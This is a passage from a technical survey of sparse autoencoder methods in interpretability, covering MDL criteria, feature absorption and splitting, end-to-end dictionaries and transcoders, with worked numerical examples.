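Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion by training SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They set a tolerance of 0.0150 for the mean squared error and trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to meet it, typically for more than 1,000 passes over the data. They then rounded the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allowed. About 5 bits per nonzero strength was enough, and the rounding changed the error by only about 0.0001. Finally, they computed the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths and added up the entropies.

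Among SAEs with equal error, the bit count was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, whereas selecting by L0 would favor the sparsest SAE. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 needed many bits to record the strengths of their many active latents, which were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 needed many bits to identify each active latent, and their latents resembled whole digits copied from the dataset. The SAE with the lowest bit count had latents shaped like pen strokes, which could appear in several different digits.

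Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, so this result is encouraging, but it comes from the paper's only experiment. The SAEs were trained on images, not a network's activations, and the judgment that strokes are the better parts is based on visual inspection. The widest SAEs also needed early stopping to prevent overfitting, which left their latents noisy and may have made them look worse.

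The method also requires researchers to train a whole range of SAEs before counting any bits, because it only compares finished ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss, which would avoid the search. They also noticed, but didn't test systematically, that the bit count seemed to start rising at about the width where dead latents, which never activate, became more common.

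### Two features and their overlap

Their account of feature splitting is easier to check because it needs only two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both latents are active when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and the two together, so at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the split one has a lower average L0, by the probability that A and B occur together.

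Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs. An active latent always has the same strength here, so the sender only has to say which latents are active. If each latent has its own code, the costs are sums of entropies. When A and B are independent, both occur on 1% of inputs, and the costs are

two latents: H(0.1) + H(0.1) = 0.938 bits

three latents: H(0.09) + H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits

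Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the bit count, so the two simple latents are better under MDL. If the features nearly always occur together, on 9% of inputs, the three latents take H(0.01) + H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits while the two simple latents still take 0.938, so splitting is better. The two options take the same number of bits when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

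This rule is more discriminating than L0, which would favor splitting in every case. But the preference doesn't come from a difference in the information the codes contain, because anyone who knows which of the two latents are active can work out which of the three would be, and vice versa. A code that covered all the latents jointly would therefore use the same number of bits for both dictionaries.

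| | Two latents, coded separately | Three latents, coded separately | Either dictionary, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| A and B together on 9% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

The difference between the separate and joint code lengths measures how statistically dependent the latents are. Since the joint code length is the same for both dictionaries, choosing the dictionary with the shorter separate code means choosing the one whose latents are closer to independent. Independence may be a good property for a dictionary to have, but it is a different criterion from simplicity.

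The same difference matters in the coloured shapes example from Leask and colleagues, which has ten colours and ten shapes, with all combinations equally likely. L0 favours 100 combined latents over 20 simple ones. MDL was supposed to help, but it also favours the combinations when each latent is coded separately, because the 20 latents take 20 × H(0.1) = 9.38 bits and the 100 take 100 × H(0.01) = 8.08 bits. Separate codes don't use the fact that each object has only one colour and one shape. A code that specifies one colour and one shape would take log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, the same as specifying one of the 100 combinations.

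Including the dictionary in the description length helps only if the dataset is small. In a space of 768 dimensions, at 8 bits an entry, the 80 extra directions add about 490,000 bits. They save 1.3 bits per input, so they shorten the total description after about 380,000 inputs, which is few by the standards of language models.

### Why each latent gets its own code

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for coding the latents separately. A very compressed explanation can be useless to a person, so they also require independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation attached to a code z, this means that

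e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + e(z₃) + …

For activation vectors, the sum is ordinary addition. For descriptions in English, it could be as simple as putting adjectives side by side, such as "big", "blue" and "bouncy" before "ball". They conclude that description lengths should also add up across latents. The requirement rules out powerful nonlinear decoders, which could compress activation vectors further but would make each latent's meaning depend on all the others.

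An SAE's decoder is additive whether the latents' strengths are encoded separately or jointly, because each latent adds the same direction to the reconstruction either way. Separate coding makes more sense as a model of the reader. Someone who interprets latents one at a time gains nothing from two of them usually appearing together. On that view, the sum of entropies measures how much information a person with limited working memory has to handle, and it need not equal the length of the shortest possible code.

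The independence assumption can affect what an SAE learns. An ordinary SAE treats the patches of an image as independent. Mencattini and colleagues instead used a prior that links neighbouring patches, which amounts to coding them jointly, because a prior is also a code. The change improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, it produced latents that matched concepts more closely and covered whole regions, but it reconstructed fine detail somewhat less accurately.

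### Absorption, counted in bits

In the earlier absorption example, the general feature is active on 30% of inputs and the specific one on 10%. Latents that match these features have an L0 of 0.4. With absorption, the two latents are never active together, and the L0 falls to 0.3.

The simple formula can't correct this. When two dictionaries have the same size and precision, L0 × (B + log₂ D) is L0 times a constant, so it ranks them as L0 does. Using entropies doesn't help either if each latent has its own code. The absorbed pair still takes fewer bits, H(0.2) + H(0.1) = 1.191, compared with H(0.3) + H(0.1) = 1.350 for the pair without absorption.

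Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging the latents in a tree, where a child can be active only if its parent is. Their example is "animal" and "bird". The sender first says whether "animal" is active and mentions "bird" only if it is. For the numbers here, the specific feature is present on a third of the inputs that have the general one, so the cost is

H(0.3) + 0.3 × H(1/3) = 1.157 bits

This is lower than the absorbed pair's 1.191. L0 stays at 0.4, so a rule that counts active latents would never choose the tree. They state that the tree always takes fewer bits than coding two mutually exclusive latents separately. They also argue that trees satisfy independent additivity, since each child has a single path to its root and a person can study a whole tree as one multi-dimensional feature.

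But the absorbed pair can also have a better code. The sender can first report whether the specific latent is active and, only if it is inactive, report whether the general one is active.

| Dictionary | Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pair | Separate | 0.4 | 1.350 |
| Absorbed pair | Separate | 0.3 | 1.191 |
| Honest pair | General latent first | 0.4 | 1.157 |
| Absorbed pair | Specific latent first | 0.3 | 1.157 |

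The two bottom rows are equal because there are only three possible situations, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both codes describe them as efficiently as possible. MDL favours the honest pair only if the researcher allows codes in which a child implies its parent and forbids codes in which one latent excludes another. This restriction is an assumption about features that doesn't follow from counting bits, though it may be sensible, since people organize concepts into broader and narrower ones.

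The tree's advantage over separate coding is also small, at 0.034 bits. If every active latent also needs a strength, the honest pair requires an average of 0.1 more strengths per input. The separately coded absorbed pair is then shorter to encode again if each strength takes more than about a third of a bit. The exception is when the two features vary in strength independently, because a single absorbed latent can't reproduce both strengths and absorption would increase the error.

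### Dictionaries that learn a tree

Several recent SAEs build in a hierarchy of this kind. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent from a lower layer or no parent. If the parent is inactive, the method sets the child's strength to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction error after the first layer, after the first two, and so on, which pushes the parents to reconstruct as much as they can without their children. During training, the method periodically moves dead children to parents that have more error left to explain. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions another design, by Luo and colleagues, that learns the latents and their parent-child links together.

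Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Their tree-structured SAEs had less absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than either. This supports the idea that hierarchy helps with absorption, but it supports MDL only indirectly, because neither the training loss nor the reported comparison includes a bit count. The trees also had unusually many dead latents.

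Cao and colleagues found evidence of a weakness in the tree code. Earlier work identified one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was, but this test often produces nonsensical pairs. In one of their SAEs, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", qualified as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. In another, a latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning qualified as the parent of many others.

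A criterion based on bit count would accept a parent-child pair of latents even if the parent is meaningless. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, all of them among the 20% where the meaningless parent is active, coding it separately takes H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per token, and coding it as a child takes 0.2 × H(0.05) = 0.057. The saving depends only on how often the latents are active together, so a meaningless parent saves as many bits as a meaningful one.

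Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to find the direction that best separates the child's tokens from the rest, and require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with it. The politics latent fails this test because its probe direction aligns poorly with the direction for time.

### When a short code needs mixed latents

Other researchers use the language of compression but measure length differently. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, studies how few bits (the rate) a sender needs to keep the error (the distortion) below a given level. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the SAE objective in this form, with the L1 norm, the sum of activation strengths, as the rate. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 as the rate and assume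 that sender and receiver already share the dictionary. Neither rate includes the size of the dictionary, so in this respect both papers keep the usual sparsity assumption.

The second paper works out when the shortest explanation has to be a bad one. In its simplest example, three concepts point in directions at right angles, and an SAE has only two latents and may use both. The SAE can give one latent to concept j alone, or to the sum of i and j. The mixed latent is right when both concepts are present but wrong when j appears without i. Mixing gives the lower overall error exactly when i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j.

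Whether mixing is favored depends on how often the concepts occur together, and uncorrelated concepts can still occur together often. If i is present on 60% of all inputs regardless of j, the correlation is zero and mixing is still favored.

For SAEs whose latents each match a single concept, the paper derives a simple law under its toy assumptions:

squared error + L0 = average number of concepts present

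Each extra active latent removes exactly one unit of error. If inputs contain two concepts on average and the SAE has an L0 of 1.5, the error must be 0.5. An SAE can achieve a lower error at that L0 only by mixing concepts. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing this mixing without raising L0 or error requires changing the training data, not just the architecture or optimizer. That conclusion depends on defining rate as L0. A code that used fewer bits to send concepts together than separately would change the tradeoff.

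Evidence from real models is harder to interpret because we don't know their true concepts and so can't measure directly how mixed the latents are. The theory predicts that SAEs with both a lower L0 and a lower error should have more mixed latents. Mencattini and colleagues checked whether standard interpretability scores match this prediction in TopK SAEs trained on Gemma. A popular score, in which a language model judges how well it can explain each latent, contradicted the prediction in 89% of the pairs they compared. They take this as evidence against the score, but it could equally mean that the theory doesn't describe these SAEs, since it assumes that concepts are at right angles to each other and that latents are all-or-nothing.

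### Precision and error tolerance

The number of bits in a strength depends on how finely the sender rounds it, and this can change which dictionary gives the shorter description. The GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per strength, its description takes 1,405 bits, compared with 1,417 for a hypothetical SAE with 100,000 latents, an L0 of 60 and the same error. At 16 bits per strength, the GPT-2 SAE's description takes 1,990 bits, compared with 1,957 for the wider one.

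Ayonrinde and colleagues limit this freedom by rounding as coarsely as the error tolerance allows, with the same precision for every latent. A reader of the forum version suggested choosing the precision separately for each latent, since some may only ever be on or off. One of the authors replied that the entropy calculation already partly accounts for this, because such a latent takes at most one bit.

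The researcher still has to pick the tolerance. The same reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. An author expected so, at least when every latent gets the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If this happens, MDL gives a best dictionary for each level of error but no single best one overall. Ayonrinde and colleagues also concede that some tolerances and datasets may still favour dictionaries that memorize.

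In the older work on MDL dictionaries, the sender also transmits the error, so a worse fit takes more bits and no tolerance has to be chosen. This would be a demanding standard for SAEs, since the GPT-2 example seems to save little once corrections are included. It would also count the bits needed to describe every detail of the activation vector, whether or not the network uses it.

### Short descriptions of activations and the network's computation

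The input text is a much shorter exact description of GPT-2's activation vectors than any in the table. A receiver who has a copy of GPT-2 can run it on the text and obtain every activation vector at every layer. Naming each token takes at most 15.6 bits, about a ninetieth of the number the SAE needs, and the decoder is the network itself, which has a fixed size. This description is worthless as an explanation, because the network is what we wanted to understand. The one-hot dictionary uses the same method less efficiently, since its 1,999 bits encode the full 128-token sequence again for every token.

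Independent additivity excludes this description because its decoder runs GPT-2 instead of adding up separate parts. In practice, then, requiring an additive decoder does much of the narrowing, and the bit count chooses among the dictionaries that remain. Even among these, a short code only shows that a dictionary captures regularities in the activation vectors, some of which come from the data. For example, if two topics often appear in the same documents, a latent that combines them may save bits even if every later layer handles them separately.

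*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) measures how far GPT-2's activation vectors can be compressed when the model is split across devices and each device has to send them to the next. At one split point, 150 bits per token gave the same accuracy at predicting text as the uncompressed 12,288 bits. That is about a ninth of the SAE's 1,405 bits, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the compression scheme has to preserve the model's predictions, while the SAE has to preserve the vector itself. The compressed code also doesn't need to have interpretable parts.

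Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be a limit on how much the model's prediction loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. A dictionary could then ignore details that later layers don't use, though the bit count would still cover only the code for the activations. Researchers have also applied description length to components of the weights, which are part of the computation itself.

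## Features judged by their effect on the output: end-to-end dictionaries

Researchers can judge a dictionary by how much the network's output changes when they insert its reconstructed vectors into the network, rather than by counting bits. The aim is then to find functionally important directions, meaning that changing an activation vector along them changes the output.

Minimizing squared error favors the parts of an activation that vary most, but these can have little effect on the network's output. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the second. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first entry explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information later layers use, while one that reconstructs only the second explains 1% and leaves the output unchanged.

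Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar case at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The direction of greatest variance there is almost exactly the direction of the unusually large activation vectors at the first position of a text. When they replaced the component along this direction at all later positions with one from a different text, the predictions changed little. Their KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, the smallest among the 30 highest-variance directions. An ordinary SAE still reproduced the component faithfully, and 593 of its latents were in a cluster pointing partly away from that direction. An SAE trained on the output reproduced the component well only at the first position and had two latents in the cluster.

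The size of a reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how much it harms the model's output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, moved activation vectors in random directions and found only a weak correlation between the size of the move and the change in the model's prediction loss. The effect could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. Apollo Research, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argues more generally that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

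### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues kept the SAE's encoder and decoder and changed only the training loss. The ordinary loss, called the local loss, is ‖x − x̂‖² + φ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), where x is the activation vector at layer l, x̂ is the rebuilt vector and z is the code. The factor φ is the researcher's sparsity coefficient divided by the number of entries in x.

The end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction error. It inserts x̂ in place of x, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

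end-to-end = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The KL divergence is a weighted average of the log ratio between the two probabilities of each token, and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training passes gradients back through the later layers to the SAE but keeps the network's weights frozen. An earlier method by Tamkin and colleagues trained the network along with its dictionary, which changes the network being studied.

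The third version adds a penalty for disturbing later layers. If hₖ is the original activation vector at layer k, and ĥₖ is the one that results from inserting x̂, then

end-to-end with downstream term = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²

The sum runs over layers l + 1 to L − 1, where L is the number of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. It leaves out layer l, so the SAE has some freedom to discard parts of x that nothing later depends on.

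### Fewer latents for the same performance

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on activations from layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using about 400 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 46,080 latents. They measured how much the model's prediction loss, normally 3.139, rose when the SAE's output replaced the activation vector. They also counted live latents, those that activated at least once in 500,000 tokens. This table compares SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts.

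| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream term | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | With downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
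| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream term | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

Training on the output cut L0 to about half or less. The SAEs compared at layer 10 are only loosely matched, which slightly favors the end-to-end ones, but at layers 2 and 6 the SAE with the downstream term had a lower L0 and a smaller rise in loss than the local one. Training on the output took two to three and a half times as long. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much data noticeably improved the local SAE at layer 6. Results were similar on a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M.

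The number of live latents is weaker evidence, because Braun and colleagues could reduce it for any of the three losses by raising the learning rate, with little drop in performance at a given L0.

To compare interpretability, they had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation of each latent from its strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo use that explanation to predict the latent's activations. They scored about 200 latents per SAE. They found no difference between local SAEs and SAEs with the downstream term at similar L0. At similar performance, the SAEs with the downstream term scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. They also divided some features among fewer latents. The local SAE had separate latents for the "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the other SAE's latents responded to "by" in a broad range of contexts.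 But the SAE trained on the output had far more latents for the marker between documents.

Olmo and colleagues, however, had three people rate latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and the raters found those from end-to-end SAEs slightly less interpretable than those from ordinary TopK SAEs. The evidence on interpretability is therefore mixed, and the difference is small in either direction.

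The main result also needs some care, because the end-to-end SAEs are scored on something close to what they were trained to minimize. Bricken and colleagues had valued reconstruction training partly because the network's output could then serve as an independent check. Braun and colleagues accept losing that check, arguing that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of a network's performance. Their argument is persuasive only if the rebuilt vectors produce the output in the way the network normally does.

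### Matching the output by another route

Suppose later layers add two quantities, u and v, to get the output. The original activation vector gives u = 1 and v = 0. An SAE that gives u = 0 and v = 1 produces the same output, so its KL divergence is zero. But a researcher who studied the SAE's latents would conclude that the network relies on v here, even though it normally relies on u. Braun and colleagues themselves noted that a latent might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network doesn't use, or uses for something else. The wider concern is practical, because end-to-end transcoders, which apply similar training to a layer's computation, have failed when the test protocol changed.

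*Identifying functionally important features* found that purely end-to-end SAEs left activation vectors at every later layer much further from the originals than a local SAE did, although the output was similar. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different directions, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. In the paper's forum discussion, one commenter said these directions might still activate on similar inputs, which would make the instability less serious, but had not checked.

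Part of the difference comes from length alone. GPT-2 rescales a vector before each layer processes it, so a vector that is too short can have much the same effect as one of the right length. At layer 6, excluding the first position, the end-to-end SAE's vectors averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Correcting for scale made the later layers match much better, but the local SAE still matched them best.

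The downstream term removes most of these problems. With it, errors in the later layers were almost the same as with a local SAE, and different seeds gave similar latents. In the example with u and v, the term would penalize the substitution by adding a squared error of 2 at any layer where those quantities appear.

However, the downstream penalty only makes the later activations about as accurate as a local SAE does, which still leaves errors. It also measures those errors by squared distance, the standard that end-to-end training was meant to replace. It can therefore penalize a large change that doesn't matter more than a small one that does. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may encourage less functionally important latents. The SAE that successfully ignored the useless direction at layer 10 was trained with a weak downstream penalty, with β set to 0.05, compared with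 2.5 at the other two layers.

### Whether single latents matter

If training on the output finds functionally important directions, adding one of them to an activation vector should change the output more than adding the direction of a latent from an ordinary, locally trained SAE. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this on Braun and colleagues' layer-6 SAEs in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and found that the end-to-end directions did not have a larger effect. Among SAEs with an L0 of around 30, latents from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the output least. Latents from the SAE trained with the downstream term had less effect than local latents for small additions, and the difference shrank for larger ones.

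The test is limited because it added latents in texts where they were not active, so it measured a direction's effect outside its usual context. Lee and Heimersheim also caution that equal L0 may be an unfair basis for comparison, because an end-to-end SAE explains more performance at the same L0. Still, the result shows that the loss doesn't fully serve its purpose. KL divergence measures the effect of the whole reconstruction, and it can be low without each latent having a large effect. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures features individually by ablating one and recording how much further the output moves from the original.

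Lee and Heimersheim also added vectors to the activations in the direction of each SAE's reconstruction error. For end-to-end SAEs, the output changed little until the added vector reached a length of about 50, then changed rapidly. By comparison, two real activation vectors at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Training seems to have put the errors in directions that have little effect on the output, but only up to a certain size.

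### A short fine-tune of ordinary SAEs

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked whether the expensive training was necessary. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

fine-tuning loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

The factor α is the current squared error divided by the current KL divergence, so both parts contribute equally and the total stays at the scale of the original squared error. A sparsity penalty set for ordinary training therefore keeps roughly the same weight. The squared error is measured at the SAE's own layer, unlike Braun and colleagues' downstream term.

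This short fine-tune removed 20–50% of the rise in prediction loss. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it took about half as long as training SAEs on the combined loss from the start. It matched or beat those SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same prediction loss but much worse reconstruction, which again shows that the output only loosely constrains the activation vector.

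Karvonen also found that more than half of the benefit remained when he restricted the change in the SAE's weights to rank two, so it could act along only two directions. Combining different corrections added little benefit. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected source of error. Braun and colleagues had inferred from the performance gap that local SAEs must be learning features that aren't maximally important. Karvonen's results weaken that inference, because local SAEs can close much of the gap without learning a new dictionary.

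SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout had similar prediction loss to ordinary ones but scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests. One of those tests, RAVEL, checks whether a researcher can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others. Fine-tuning substantially improved RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered them for TopK SAEs.

Karvonen suggests that the lower scores may come from training on consecutive tokens, since end-to-end training can't shuffle activation vectors from different texts. The scores could also be lower because the tests favor tidy features over the ones a network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three simple baselines matched fully trained SAEs, so a modest lead on such evaluations doesn't establish which dictionary describes the network more accurately.

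### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues bring in the output without putting it in the loss. Their gradient SAE still trains on squared error but selects its k active latents differently. For latent i, let gᵢ be the rate at which the model's prediction loss changes as the activation vector moves along that latent's direction. The SAE keeps the k latents with the highest values of

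zᵢ(1 + β|gᵢ|)

With β = 1, a latent with strength 2 and gradient 0.1 scores 2.2, while one with strength 1 and gradient 3 scores 4. The weaker latent scores higher because the output is more sensitive to it. Gradients are tiny in practice, so Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000.

On GPT-2, gradient SAEs preserved the model's predictions slightly better than TopK SAEs at the same L0, and human raters found the two about equally interpretable. Adding a latent's direction raised the probability of the tokens it pointed toward by more than five times as much, on average, for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. The average was higher because fewer gradient SAE latents had no effect, while the most influential latents were about equally strong in both kinds of SAE.

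This rule selects latents using the prediction loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next, so the set of active latents depends on that token too. Two identical activation vectors followed by different tokens could therefore receive different codes. The code then describes both what the network represented before seeing the next token and how the activation vector relates to that token.

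### Which readouts survive compression

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, considers all the quantities that a linear readout could recover from the activation vectors, rather than one output from one frozen network. "Decoder" here means such a readout, not the half of the SAE that rebuilds the vector.

Put n activation vectors in the rows of a matrix X, and list a target value for each in y. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimize

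(1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Its predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Fitting a new readout to the reconstructed vectors X̂ gives a second set of predictions, K_X̂ y. The distortion is the squared distance between these and the predictions from the original vectors, ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖². Deshpande adds this distortion, averaged over random targets y, to the usual squared reconstruction error and still limits the number of active latents.

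Squared error is not enough to judge an SAE, because two SAEs with the same squared error can distort the same readout by different amounts. Suppose the activation vectors for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. With λ = 0.5, SAE A has a distortion of 0.037 for a readout that picks out the first input and zero for one that picks out the second. For SAE B, the two values are swapped.

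The new term also reduces the advantage of large directions. Suppose the only limit is on the number of directions kept. Dropping a direction with squared size s then adds s to the squared error and (s/(s + nλ))² to the distortion. If nλ = 1, dropping directions with s = 100 and s = 1 adds 100 and 1 to the squared error, but 0.98 and 0.25 to the distortion. The order doesn't change, so a large direction is still kept ahead of a smaller one even if later layers ignore it. Random targets test whether information can be recovered, regardless of whether the network recovers it. Deshpande shows that weighting particular targets more heavily can change the order, but the researcher has to know which quantities matter.

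In three pairs of SAEs trained at block 8 of GPT-2 small, the method reduced distortion by 10.6–11.4% with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When Deshpande inserted the rebuilt vectors into the frozen model, KL divergence on ordinary text was 1–3% lower than with the paired SAEs, but accuracy fell by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on a task where the model has to pick the right name to complete a sentence. Keeping information available to new readouts doesn't guarantee that the existing network can use it, and average KL divergence can be good even when a particular behavior is damaged.

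### The same preference for fewer active latents

None of these methods removes the incentive for feature absorption. In the earlier example of a general and a specific feature, the pair of latents that matches the two features and the absorbed pair both reconstruct every activation vector exactly, so inserting either leaves the later layers and the output unchanged. The KL divergence and the downstream error are zero for both pairs, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the absorbed pair, as in an ordinary SAE. Karvonen's measurements are consistent with this, since SAEs trained throughout on the combined loss did worse than ordinary ones on some tests, including absorption.

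The same reasoning applies to the dictionary with one latent for every combination of color and shape. If it reconstructs the vectors exactly, training on the output can't rule it out, and it still needs only one active latent at a time. Training on the output can keep an SAE from using latents for variation that doesn't affect the output, but it can't distinguish two dictionaries that have the same effect on the network. End-to-end SAEs change what a reconstruction has to preserve, but their training still favors the dictionary with the fewest active latents for each activation vector.

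## Decomposing what a layer computes: transcoders

An end-to-end SAE trains on the network's output, but its latents still describe an activation vector at one point in the network. They show what the vector contains, but not how the network produced it. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a layer. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so each latent describes part of the computation between them.

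Researchers mostly train transcoders on MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer uses attention to move information between tokens and an MLP to process each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Its neurons are the entries of the vector between the two multiplications.

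Suppose an MLP takes a number x and outputs |x|, using one neuron for ReLU(x) and another for ReLU(−x). An SAE trained on the output needs only one latent, with strength |x|, to represent it perfectly. That latent has the same strength for 2 and −2, so it doesn't show that the layer handles positive and negative numbers separately. A transcoder has to compute the output from the input, so it needs two latents, which read opposite directions in the input and write the same direction in the output.

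### The change to the loss

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave transcoders their first thorough test. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and its output ŷ is a prediction of the MLP's output. The loss therefore compares ŷ with MLP(x) instead of with x:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

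Latent i reads along the direction eᵢ, row i of the encoder matrix U, and writes along dᵢ. Transcoders keep the assumptions that few latents are active on each input and that their contributions add linearly, but they drop the requirement to reconstruct the activation vector they take as input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats transcoders as a special case of weight decomposition.

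Training a transcoder to predict a layer's output doesn't solve the hard cases for sparsity. If the layer passed its input through unchanged, MLP(x) would equal x and the transcoder loss would be the ordinary SAE loss, so feature absorption would lower the loss just as it does for an SAE.

### Connections that hold for every input

The main reason to train transcoders is to trace how latents in different layers affect each other, which is hard to do with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine one SAE latent for Polish surnames before an MLP and another latent after it. An experiment on one text may show that the surname latent helped activate the later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the surname latent would have the same effect in another text. The effect can vary because it passes through many neurons whose responses depend on the input.

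Transcoders avoid this problem because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. A latent i in an earlier layer adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream, and a latent j in a later layer measures the stream along eⱼ. Leaving aside the rescaling before each layer, latent i therefore contributes this amount to latent j's measurement:

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ changes with the text, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it gives one connection strength for all inputs. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 2 to the later latent's measurement when its strength is 4, and nothing when it is inactive. An attention head can also carry the contribution from an earlier token to a later one. The fixed part then includes a weight matrix from the head, and the varying part includes the head's attention from the later token to the earlier one.

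The same calculation shows which tokens activate a latent directly, using the dot product of eᵢ with the vector the model assigns to each token. For one GPT-2 latent, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

To test how informative these connections are, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what several latents did without reading any text that activated them. One latent's connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and opening parentheses. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

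They also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping only a handful of transcoder latents in one MLP preserved most of the model's performance, while matching this took many more neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all years equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer's performance.

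### Skip transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in prediction loss at the same L0 on GPT-2 small and two small open models from the Pythia family. However, they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, too small a difference to favor either method.

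Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference and also improved the design. A transcoder with 32 active latents can change its output in at most 32 directions when its input changes slightly, while a real MLP can respond in far more. They therefore added a second path, which multiplies the input by a learned matrix S:

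ŷ = c + Sx + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

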